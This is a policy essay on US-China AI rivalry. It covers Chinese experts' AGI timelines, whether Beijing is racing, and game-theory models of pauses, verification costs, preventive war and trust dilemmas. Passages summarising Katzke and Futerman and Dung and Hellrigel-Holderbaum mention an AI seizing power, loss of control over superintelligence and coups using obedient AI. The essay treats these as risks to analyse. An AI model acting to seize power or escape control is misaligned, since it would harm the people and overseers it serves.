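In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. The advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it.

Views published since then differ more about risk than about dates. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong around early December 2026 that development comes first and that fears should not lead to curbs on it. According to SIA.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian summary of his remarks, he would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is more cautious. China Daily's *Superintelligence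 development* (2026) reproduces an interview with a People's Daily commentator in which his position on superintelligence was "better slow than sorry".

Some senior Chinese scientists warn of a near-term danger from AI-enabled cyberattacks, but this danger would not require AGI. In April 2026 Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met Western colleagues in London. Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that the scientists signed a statement warning that, within a year, groups with limited technical ability could gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states now have.

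Other scholars want China to compete hard for users. In *China's AI Strategy*, Renmin University professor Di Dongsheng argues that the state should use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt cheap Chinese AI, even at a loss. He compares this to grabbing land.

American forecasts about AI circulate openly in China. In August 2026 Sina Finance, a popular news site, published 余华莘's column *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Human existential risk and frontier AI research"), which presents Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI will very likely arrive before 2030. In September the state-run Global Times reported a warning by three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade; Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* translates the report. Chinese officials who do not expect AGI soon have therefore probably heard the argument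 that it is near and remain unconvinced.

### Is China racing?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They see none of the secrecy and tight technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Graylin thinks the United States is pursuing superintelligence while China is pursuing "good enough" AI in as many places as possible. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, writes that Chinese officials want AI in every part of the economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

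Sceptics can reply that China is racing in secret. A secret national programme would need a great many chips, a lot of electricity and many of the country's best researchers. The scenario *AI 2027* had China's leaders start to pool its AI research in mid-2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had seen no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2025, and Rendall and his co-authors, writing in the autumn of 2026, report none. This is moderately good evidence against a secret programme, because China has so few advanced chips that a large one would probably have to take them from companies, whose public models would then fall behind. The gap with American models may be growing, but the tighter American curbs explain that more simply. American intelligence agencies may also know things that scholars do not, as Graylin acknowledges.

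Another possibility is that China would race if it had the chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction Chinese developers have taken to both Beijing's policy and constraints on the industry, and only the policy is a choice. Liang said in the same 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Qian also thinks a shortage of chips and memory is holding China back. China's large electricity supply doesn't solve this, because industry uses almost two-thirds of it and spare power cannot replace missing chips.

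The best evidence of whether Beijing expects AGI soon is how it responded when it could buy better chips. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing made companies seek permission to buy it, then restricted imports until Nvidia stopped shipping. The arithmetic for American export controls applies here in reverse. By refusing American chips, China accepts weaker AI until its own chipmakers catch up, in return for independence afterwards. If catching up takes eight years, a government whose median forecast puts AGI three years away should refuse the chips only if its yearly gain after catching up is more than five times its yearly loss before. If its median forecast is 20 years, a yearly gain of a third of the yearly loss is enough.

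China gave something up by refusing the chips, so the refusal is better evidence of what Beijing believes than a speech would be. It is not conclusive, because Beijing may distrust American hardware or want leverage in negotiations. It also does not show what Beijing would do once Chinese factories could supply enough chips.

Open releases are weaker evidence that China is not racing. A country that hoped to be secretly ahead when AGI arrived would lose part of its lead whenever one of its laboratories published its model and methods. But Graylin points out that the companies release their models for commercial reasons. Alibaba wants cloud customers and DeepSeek wants to attract researchers. A company can also publish one model and keep a better one.

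The public evidence suggests that the Chinese state is not racing to AGI, though some Chinese companies might if they could. It doesn't show how the state would behave if it had plenty of chips or came to share the American timeline. Rendall and his co-authors warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold.

### When only one side expects AGI soon

Suppose Washington's median estimate for the arrival of AGI is three years away and Beijing's is 20. The 20 is a guess, since the Chinese officials and documents described here give no date. Suppose also that each country needs two years to detect cheating and respond. Washington's δ is then 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, and Beijing's is 2^(−2/20), or 0.93.

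With the invented payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold discount factor is 0.5. Both governments' discount factors are above it, so they can keep a truce even though one expects AGI 17 years before the other. The difference in timelines matters when cheating is more tempting. If racing while the other side holds back is worth 11 points, and holding back alone loses 6, the threshold rises to 0.8, which lies between the two governments' discount factors.

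| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival time (M) | 3 years | 20 years |
| Discount factor (δ) | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Further rounds it expects | 1.7 | 13.9 |
| Immediate gain from cheating | 8 | 8 |
| Expected later loss from cheating | 3.4 | 27.9 |

Washington gains by cheating on a truce, and Beijing, which does not, can predict that Washington will cheat. If Beijing holds back while Washington races, it gets −6 in that round instead of 1, and its restraint gains it nothing later. So Beijing races too, even though it values a truce at about 45 points in total and an open race at about 15. Beijing's patience cannot preserve the truce, because only fear of Chinese retaliation can restrain Washington, and Washington expects AGI to arrive before retaliation does it much harm.

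Beijing therefore races in this example without expecting AGI soon or hoping to dominate anyone. An American official who saw the Chinese crash programme might easily conclude that Beijing had shared his timeline all along.

Better terms from Beijing would preserve the truce only if they included a concession worth more to Washington than what Beijing gave up, as a trade concession might be. Washington would need 4.7 points a round from the truce instead of 3 to make keeping it worthwhile, and Beijing would need at least about 1.7 to avoid being tempted to cheat too. Together they need 6.4 points, but the truce produces only 6. Making concessions in advance would not solve the problem, since Washington would be tempted again as soon as they stopped.

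Faster retaliation would also work if China could answer American cheating within about eleven and a half months instead of two years. American chip controls make this harder because a country short of chips takes longer to train a model in response.

A long timeline also weakens the motive for restraint. Someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away has little reason to give up development now to prevent unsafe AGI, and Gao's insistence on putting development first fits this view. If Beijing valued the truce at less than about 1.7 points a round, it would be tempted to cheat despite its patience.

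### Misreading the other side

Neither government knows the other's timeline, so each must guess when deciding whether to hold back. Suppose the rival will either keep a truce until someone breaks it or race from the start. The table shows how likely the rival must be to keep the truce for holding back to be worthwhile.

| | Racing alone is worth 5 | Racing alone is worth 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington (median 3 years) | 42% | never worthwhile |
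| Beijing (median 20 years) | 4% | 26% |

In the first column, if Beijing would keep the truce, Washington expects 8.1 points from holding back and 6.7 from racing, a difference of 1.4. If Beijing races, holding back leaves Washington 1 point worse off. Washington should therefore hold back only if it thinks the chance that Beijing will cooperate is above 1/2.4, or about 42 per cent. With a 20-year median timeline, a truce is worth so much more that a 4 per cent chance is enough.

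An American official who put the chance of Chinese cooperation at 30 per cent would therefore race if he expected AGI in three years and hold back if he expected it in 20. He can do more harm by misjudging China when his timeline is shorter.

Each side's statements about its timeline are poor evidence, because a government that meant to race would also deny it. Translation adds errors. Yu's *Qiushi* article mentions the Party leadership's call to seize the "commanding heights". An American who saw only those words might think they meant AGI, but the full phrase is about industrial applications of AI. Chinese readers could make a similar mistake when Trump's officials talk about "SI".

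Chinese commentators may also see a hostile motive in any American position. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports the view of Chinese experts that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to stop both aim to contain China. Someone who believes this sees no difference between an American who wants a pause because he expects AGI in three years and one who wants to protect a lead.

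Spending is harder to fake than a speech, but it mainly shows what companies believe. Graylin puts American companies' AI commitments at more than $800 billion a year. A Chinese official might take that as proof that Washington expects AGI soon, though most of the money is private and some companies would spend it just to sell more cloud services. An American could misread ByteDance's $70 billion in the same way. It would help to know how much of each company's computing power goes to training new models rather than serving customers, but outsiders rarely do.

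In the late 1950s the US Air Force predicted from Soviet factory capacity that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to have. The Soviet Union had only a handful. The Foreign Policy article that Minval Politika summarises compares this error to the present fear that China will reach AGI first. Qian similarly complains that Americans mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for capabilities.

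Washington could also make the opposite mistake and trust a China that was secretly racing. If China hid its cheating for two years, an official with a median AGI forecast of three years would see a 37 per cent chance that AGI arrived before anyone noticed, compared with 7 per cent for an official with a 20-year median. The official with the shorter timeline would want much stronger proof of Chinese restraint and have less time to get it.

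## Can an agreement last if the time to answer cheating keeps shrinking?

The calculations so far used a fixed response time for each government. A government also has a response window, the time before a rival's secret advance has gone too far for it to answer. A long pause in AI development would shorten that window because chip factories would keep working, and a country that broke the pause in its third year would have far more computing power than one that broke it in its first. A government that needs nine months to respond is safe with a twelve-month window and exposed with an eight-month one, even if its spies and laboratories are as good as ever.

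### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, proposed a long pause of this kind in July 2026. Its Plan A is a year-by-year story, running to 2040, of how the United States and China could avoid a race to superintelligence. Scott Alexander summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He co-wrote *AI 2027* and some of Plan A, so his account is sympathetic. The story assumes that American leaders choose wisely, but that other countries cheat whenever cheating would help them.

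The two governments reach their agreement in 2029. Since neither trusts the other, the agreement has to work even if both are trying to cheat. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. They trace existing chips through customer records and the electricity use of large data centres. Each government then moves its chips into licensed data centres that the other may inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

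After that, AI keeps improving under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same pace. In 2035 they pause at about the level of top human experts and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe, then restart in 2040.

Alexander argues that the two countries should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two, because it may not last. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades but have now lapsed, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a few hidden machines might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI. One country might already be using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips for a secret military programme, which the AI Futures Project estimates would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

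### How fast a follower catches up

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 working paper, Texas A&M economist Li Gan calculates how long two rivals could keep up a pause like the one in Plan A. Gan doesn't name the rivals, but the follower starts six months behind the leader, which is close to most estimates of China's lag.

Gan measures capability on an index from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The follower progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

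If the leader alone stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down. It needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. Gan gives a simple formula for the case in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. The catch-up time, as a multiple of the original lead, is

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. A follower that gets 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion has a u of 4, so it needs about twice the original lead. A follower that copied nothing would need exactly the original lead. The 12 months are an input to the model, however. The AI Futures Project proposed that figure, and Gan chose the rate of diffusion to match it.

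If both countries pause, their models stay as they are while safety research continues and computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research only twice as fast, so after 24 months the follower could do its own research four times as fast as at the start. Diffusion doesn't speed up, because it depends on the gap, which hasn't changed. Overall, the time a cheating follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.74 months.

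An inspection rule that suits the first month of the pause can fail later. If the follower starts cheating in month 12, it catches up 8.61 months later. Inspectors who had promised to find any cheating within a year could find it during the tenth month of cheating, within their deadline but after the follower had pulled ahead.

### What monitoring has to cost

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for inspections good enough to deter cheating. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

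| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like Axelrod's, but Gan builds the payoffs from stated assumptions. Survival is worth 1 point to each country, and control over the outcome is worth another 4, split equally unless one country breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 points and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, from a mutual pause, while a country that breaks out undetected gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2.

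The countries agree on a level of monitoring, which sets how quickly inspectors tend to find cheating. If inspectors find it within the response window, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. A country that keeps to the agreement is certain of 2.5, so it would gain 0.7 by cheating undetected and lose 1.5 if caught. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of being caught is at least 32 per cent (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5)). With a 12-month window, monitoring that would find a cheat after 31 months on average is enough to give that chance. In Gan's example, this monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 points.

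Neither country will give up more for monitoring than it gains from the truce, which is 1.5 points (2.5 minus 1.0). Giving up 1.5 points gets it monitoring that would find a cheat after 18 months on average. That monitoring needs 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window, to reach a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat. If the follower could catch up any faster, monitoring strong enough to deter it would require giving up more than the truce gains.

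| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost to each country | Payoff left from the truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, a truce with adequate monitoring gives each country a lower payoff than the 1.0 it would get from an open race, and Gan says cooperation is no longer "supportable". Inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would agree to pay them.

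A 32 per cent chance of detection deters a government that weighs the odds exactly as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring. Each country would lose about 5.2 points to that monitoring, far more than the 1.5 it gains from the truce. With these numbers, an agreement that had to be safe against a reckless rival would not be worth making.

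### What moves the date

Gan changes the assumptions one at a time to see how long cooperation remains supportable.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None (base case) | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months after cheating is found | 10.9 |
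| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would get 60 per cent of control in an open race | 2.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

If monitoring costs twice as much, deterrence is too expensive from the first day, because it needs a window of 13.79 months and the follower's is only 12. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the 36-month pause that Gan considers. By month 31.8, less time remains in the pause than the follower needs to catch up, so the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed.

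Matched safety research makes the truce more valuable. In the base case, the follower's safety research is slower than the leader's. If the agreement commits both countries to the leader's standard, Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe during the truce in the model from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent. The truce is then worth 2.6 points, cheating is less tempting, and each country will pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months.

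The agreement also ends sooner when the two countries are more evenly matched. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing would catch up in 4.4 months. At the base cost, cooperation would then not be supportable even on the first day. This suggests a case for American chip controls that does not depend on winning a race, since a slower China would give Washington more warning of cheating. But the same controls make it harder for China to respond if Washington cheats. Gan assumes that the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond when the leader cheats. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation stops being supportable at month 12.4.

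The row about control shows that the better both sides expect Washington to do in an open race, the harder it is to hold Beijing to a deal. If the leader expects 60 per cent of control in such a race, the follower is left with 40 per cent. The follower then gains less from a truce and more from breaking out, so the agreement lasts barely more than two months.

### Where a short timeline comes in

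These dates all assume that governments do not discount the future. If they do, being caught late matters less to a government that cheats, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring and cooperation ends earlier. Gan's dates are therefore the latest possible for the inputs chosen. In a supplement, Gan varies the discount rate along with other inputs. The growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring change the date most.

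Gan's payoffs can also be used to estimate roughly how much a short AGI timeline matters by comparison, though Gan does not do this. Suppose a secret programme has a 1.9 per cent chance of reaching AGI each month, the rate that a three-year median implies, and that a cheat who reaches it before inspectors find out keeps the 3.2 points. The critical window then rises from 6.9 months to about 7.5, and cooperation can no longer be supported from around month 16 or 17, instead of month 19. With a one-year median, that point comes around month ten.

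Someone who expects AGI in three years would therefore lose only two or three months of agreement, while a government that needs two months to restart its laboratories would lose eight. This is partly because a belief that AGI is near matters less when the punishment is quick. A cheater in Gan's model risks losing the prize itself, and soon, while a cheater in the repeated game mostly risks worse relations over many later years.

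### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan describes the payoffs as illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Different values would give different dates, or none. The game also covers only one review, at which each country decides whether to pause or advance until the outcome is settled. Under a real treaty the two sides would meet repeatedly, and each could base its choice at one review on what the other did at the last. Gan accepts that this could make agreement easier. False alarms could make it harder, as could governments changing their investment in computing power because of the pause.

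Cooperation is not guaranteed even where it can be sustained. If each country expects the other to advance, each does better by advancing too, so mutual racing is always an equilibrium in the model. Monitoring makes a truce possible for governments that already expect it to hold, but the model does not show how they would come to expect that.

Much also depends on when a breakout counts as decisive. Gan treats the follower as having won once it passes the paused leader. In the same simulation, however, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the top of the index first, in month 39.6, because the follower loses its main source of progress once it is ahead and has nothing left to copy. Passing the leader is therefore a victory only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war. The shrinking window is a serious worry for someone who agrees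 with Aschenbrenner, but of little concern to someone who agrees with Fearon that nuclear weapons would blunt such a lead.

The assumed risks also matter. In Gan's simulations, racing from the start carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, twice the 40 per cent in the game. With the simulated risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in disaster. The follower would know this, so the leader's threat to restart would not deter it. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, so cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

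This is also a working paper by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the code and says he checked all the output. Its dates deserve little confidence, but its finding that the time to answer cheating shrinks deserves more, because it follows from simple premises. If a pause freezes models while chips keep accumulating where a cheat can use them, a breakout takes less time the later it starts.

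### Would Plan A outlast the clock?

Plan A's five-year pause is about three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's base case. The comparison is unfair to Plan A in one respect, because Gan assumes the follower cheats with its whole research programme and all the chips accumulated since the pause began. Plan A would put new chips under joint control and leave a cheat with perhaps 1.5 per cent of its old ones.

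By a rough calculation with Gan's equations, a follower that kept only 1.5 per cent of its research computing power and got no new chips would need about 33 months to catch up instead of 12. That time would not shrink as the pause went on, so it would stay far above the critical window for all five years. The AI Futures Project estimates more than a decade, but that is the time to gain a decisive advantage, not just to catch up. Gan's equations also let a follower learn from the leader without using any chips, which favours the cheat.

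Controlling the chip supply therefore does more for Plan A than inspecting models would. Plan A is weakest when the pause ends. In Gan's simulation, the leader needs 18 months to cross the index at full speed, but only 3.6 months after a 36-month pause, because it has accumulated three years of chips. Without limits on the restart, the most dangerous part of development would take only a few months. Plan A would have to keep its shared ceiling after the pause to prevent this.

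Each of these schemes works only if governments can see what their own companies are doing. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon model a two-stage game. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state complies, races openly or cheats in secret. Sytsma and Moon conclude that a state that can't see into its own industry can't prove to a rival that it is keeping its word. The rival that has more to lose from openness therefore determines whether restraint is feasible.

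They also find that verification deters cheating less as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish it. They argue that only measures tied to what happens after AGI may still deter cheating at that stage. For example, two governments might agree to share the income from AGI, with any government that cheats losing its share.

The size of such a forfeit can be estimated from the earlier condition with a prize. A government with a three-year median, a one-year response time and a prize of 100 points expects to gain about 15 points by cheating, after allowing for retaliation. A forfeit of more than 15 points, due whenever AGI arrived, would remove that gain. But by then the country that owed it might be too powerful for anyone to enforce it. A forfeit can work if a lead in AGI is valuable but not decisive, but it fails if the leader can ignore everyone else.

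### Near and distant races

Computer scientists studying competition between AI developers had already found that retaliation loses its force near the end of a race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers racing for supremacy in a field of AI, which takes a certain number of steps to reach. At each step, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Some developers always take precautions and some never do. Others start by taking precautions and then copy their rival's last move, as in tit for tat. Over many races, developers imitate those who earn more.

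When supremacy is near, the final prize matters much more than any income along the way. If skipping precautions makes developers 1.5 times as fast, two careful developers do better than two careless ones when a careless developer's risk of disaster is above 33 per cent. But a careless developer that faces a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness spreads as long as the risk is below 78 per cent. Between those two figures, everyone would be better off taking precautions, but competition leads developers to skip them. Han and his co-authors conclude that regulation is needed in this range, and that outside it the developers' own interests lead to the better outcome.

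When supremacy is distant, a developer that copies its rival loses only one step to a careless rival, then matches it. Retaliation has time to work, and careful behaviour can survive at much lower levels of risk. Han and colleagues also find conditions in which careful developers win out even though society would gain from more risk-taking. The general pattern holds with more than two developers, and when a disaster hurts everyone instead of only the developer that caused it.

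The 33 and 78 per cent figures describe a population of companies imitating each other over many races, so they don't apply to Washington and Beijing. But retaliation between two governments also needs time to work.

### Sabotage and repetition

The discussion so far has assumed a country that distrusts its rival can only speed up its own work, but it could also slow the rival down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND and published in June, models the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other.

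Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, and finds that they strengthen the incentive to compete. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a prize for being ahead can break a truce that would otherwise hold. In Root's account, repeating the game also makes competition worse, which is surprising because in Axelrod's account repetition is what makes reciprocity possible.

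This can happen, for example, when an advantage won today also brings gains later. Gan cites a 2000 article by the economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas, who showed that for this reason rivals can fight even when neither misjudges the other. With the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a country that cheats first keeps a lasting edge and gets 2 points a round in the open race that follows, instead of 1. Cheating still gains 2 points at once, but it now loses only 1 point in each later round. The threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the longest response time that a government with a three-year median could tolerate falls from three years to about 21 months.

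Pre-emptive strikes make Root's games even less stable. The two countries have grounds to cooperate on limiting the spread of AI to other states only when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten them both, such as misuse, loss of control over AI, or that spread itself.

### Striking before the balance shifts

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why a country can have a reason to strike first even if it wants nothing its rival has. A country that is about to become much stronger would often like to buy off a rival that is still strong, which requires promising the rival a good share of later benefits. But if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rising country is certain to want to break that promise once it is stronger, and a rival that foresees this strikes while it still has the power to do so.

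An example with invented numbers shows why speed matters. The United States and China divide 100 points a year for ten years. China could fight now and secure 40 points a year, or 400 in total. The United States will have AGI next year, and China could then secure only 10 points a year by fighting. Washington could give China all 100 points this year and promise it a large share later, but once it had AGI it would have no reason to give more than 10 a year. China can therefore expect at most 190 points from peace, so it fights now.

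Suppose AGI changes the balance slowly, so that China could still secure 36 points a year if it waited until next year. Peace is then worth up to 424 points, and the two can find a deal they both prefer to war. In this example, the early arrival of AGI does less harm than a sudden shift in the balance would. An official in Beijing who expected AGI in 2029 but thought it would take twenty years to change armies and economies would have no reason to strike.

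The numbers are based on the assumption that China would gain something from war. It might gain nothing from war against a nuclear power, which is why Fearon doubts that a sane leader would try a disarming strike. Sabotage and cyberattacks on data centres cost less and are easier to deny, so Powell's logic applies more readily to them, though they could still lead to war.

A pause removes part of the problem, because nobody is about to become much stronger while it holds. Gan contrasts Powell's account, in which power visibly shifts, with a pause, in which the gap between the models stays the same and the ability to break out grows unseen. But the problem returns when the pause is due to end. If the leader can cross the index in 3.6 months after a restart, the shift that Powell worried about would come faster than without a pause, and the weaker side would know the date in advance.

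Openness may help an agreement last. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs, which argues that most large and rapid shifts in power result from a state's decision to invest in weapons, and that such an investment leads to preventive war only if rivals are uncertain about it. A state won't invest if it knows that a rival would see the investment and attack. If this is right, inspections would prevent war as well as cheating.

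This depends on the rival's threat being believable. American companies are openly spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and China has not publicly threatened to attack them for it. Chinese leaders may not expect the spending to shift the balance of power, or they may think an attack would be too dangerous. In the first case, if they came to share the American timeline, they could see the same openness as evidence of a shift they had to stop.

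Little evidence exists on how governments would behave at that point. A team at RAND has begun playing a game called Breakwater, in which players decide when to use cyberattacks or force to slow a rival's progress towards AGI. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers only observations and hypotheses from the early sessions. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the two countries restrain themselves, reassure each other, and make their own societies harder to cripple, rather than rely on threats of preventive war. Resilience would help even if restraint and reassurance failed, since a country that could absorb a rival's first use of AGI would have more time to answer it.

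## Can short timelines be a reason for restraint?

An official who expects AGI soon has less to fear from later retaliation but may have more to fear from AGI itself. If nobody yet knows how to control a system far more capable than people, the country that builds one first could lose as much as the country that comes second. Each government would then rather hold back than race, provided it trusted the other to hold back too.

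Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each will go after a hare unless he trusts the other to help catch the stag. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player would defect even if he trusted his partner to cooperate.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address people who want the United States to race. They focus on superintelligence rather than AGI because a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case getting it first could matter less. They accept two premises of the case for racing and ask what else follows from them. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about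 their own survival.

If both premises are true, a Chinese government that saw an American project nearing success would have good reason to attack it. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons it might not. Beijing might not understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and Washington would have no need to. Washington might hide the project, but this is unlikely to work because outsiders can observe data centres, electricity use and supply chains. Or Beijing might think it could still win, but then the race would be too close for Washington to have a lead it could use for safety. Espionage doesn't remove the problem either. If Chinese spies can steal the model, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, Beijing has more reason to use force.

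A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that country's survival. For one country to leave every rival behind, its AI would have to improve extremely fast, which would give researchers very little time to work out how to control it. Even if the system obeyed its owners, the few officials or executives in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans and could use it to carry out a coup.

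Anyone who rejects the military premise, as Fearon does because of nuclear deterrence, can also reject these conclusions, but then loses the main reason to race. The argument is aimed at people who think the head-start gain, G, is worth hundreds of points, and who therefore can't consistently treat the dangers as small.

Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example that seems at first to favour racing. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, accepting a 10 per cent risk to human survival.

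On the same numbers, Washington should hold back once it is reassured that the chance of China going ahead is below 10 per cent. The other dangers of racing raise that threshold. If racing also carried a separate 15 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, its total risk would be 23.5 per cent, and Washington should hold back even if the chance of China going ahead stayed at 20 per cent.

In Katzke and Futerman's version of the game, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. They conclude that verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect.

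### Which dangers change the game

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) arrive at a trust dilemma by starting with the payoffs as a supporter of racing would see them and changing them one at a time. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
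| After counting catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the payoff for a mutual race because they think AI could cause a catastrophe in several separate ways. An AI might seize power, or people might use an obedient one to do so. A rival might start a preventive war. Rapid disruption might cause one institution after another to fail, or people might gradually hand over power to AI because competition leaves them little choice. Technical research on controlling AI deals directly only with the risk that an AI seizes power. The other risks need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build.

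Racing also weakens technical safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. And showing that a model is dangerous does little good if competition keeps its developer from stopping.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that the payoff for racing alone should be lower. AI may improve gradually, in which case a decisive advantage would require being many steps ahead, and a rival who fell behind could steal or sabotage the leading model.

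After the first change, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. An open race is worse for both countries, but each still gains by racing while the other holds back. After the second, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, but a government unsure of its rival should still race, because racing is never worse and is better if the rival races. Only the last change makes the game a trust dilemma. It is also the easiest to dispute, because it raises the value of mutual restraint on the assumption that cooperation would reduce the risks and the danger of war, which sceptics of an agreement doubt. With the final payoffs, a government does better by holding back only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too.

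### Danger in the repeated game

The earlier condition for keeping a truce when there is a prize for being ahead gives a similar result. A truce holds if

(1 − h)[(R − P)/h + D] ≥ (T − R) + hG

where h is the chance that AGI arrives before the other country responds, and D is what each country loses if AGI arrives during an open race. The examples so far set D to zero. Suppose instead that it is 10, with the same invented payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a three-year median and a two-year response time. The chance h is then 0.37, and the left side is 0.63 × (2/0.37 + 10), or 9.7, where it was 3.4 before. The largest prize at which the truce holds rises from 3.8 points to about 21.

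The table gives this limit for other medians and values of D, still with a two-year response time. "None" means that cheating is worthwhile even without a prize.

| Median arrival time | D = 0 | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.8 | 21 | 174 |
| 1 year | none | 1.6 | 32 |
| 6 months | none | none | 4.7 |

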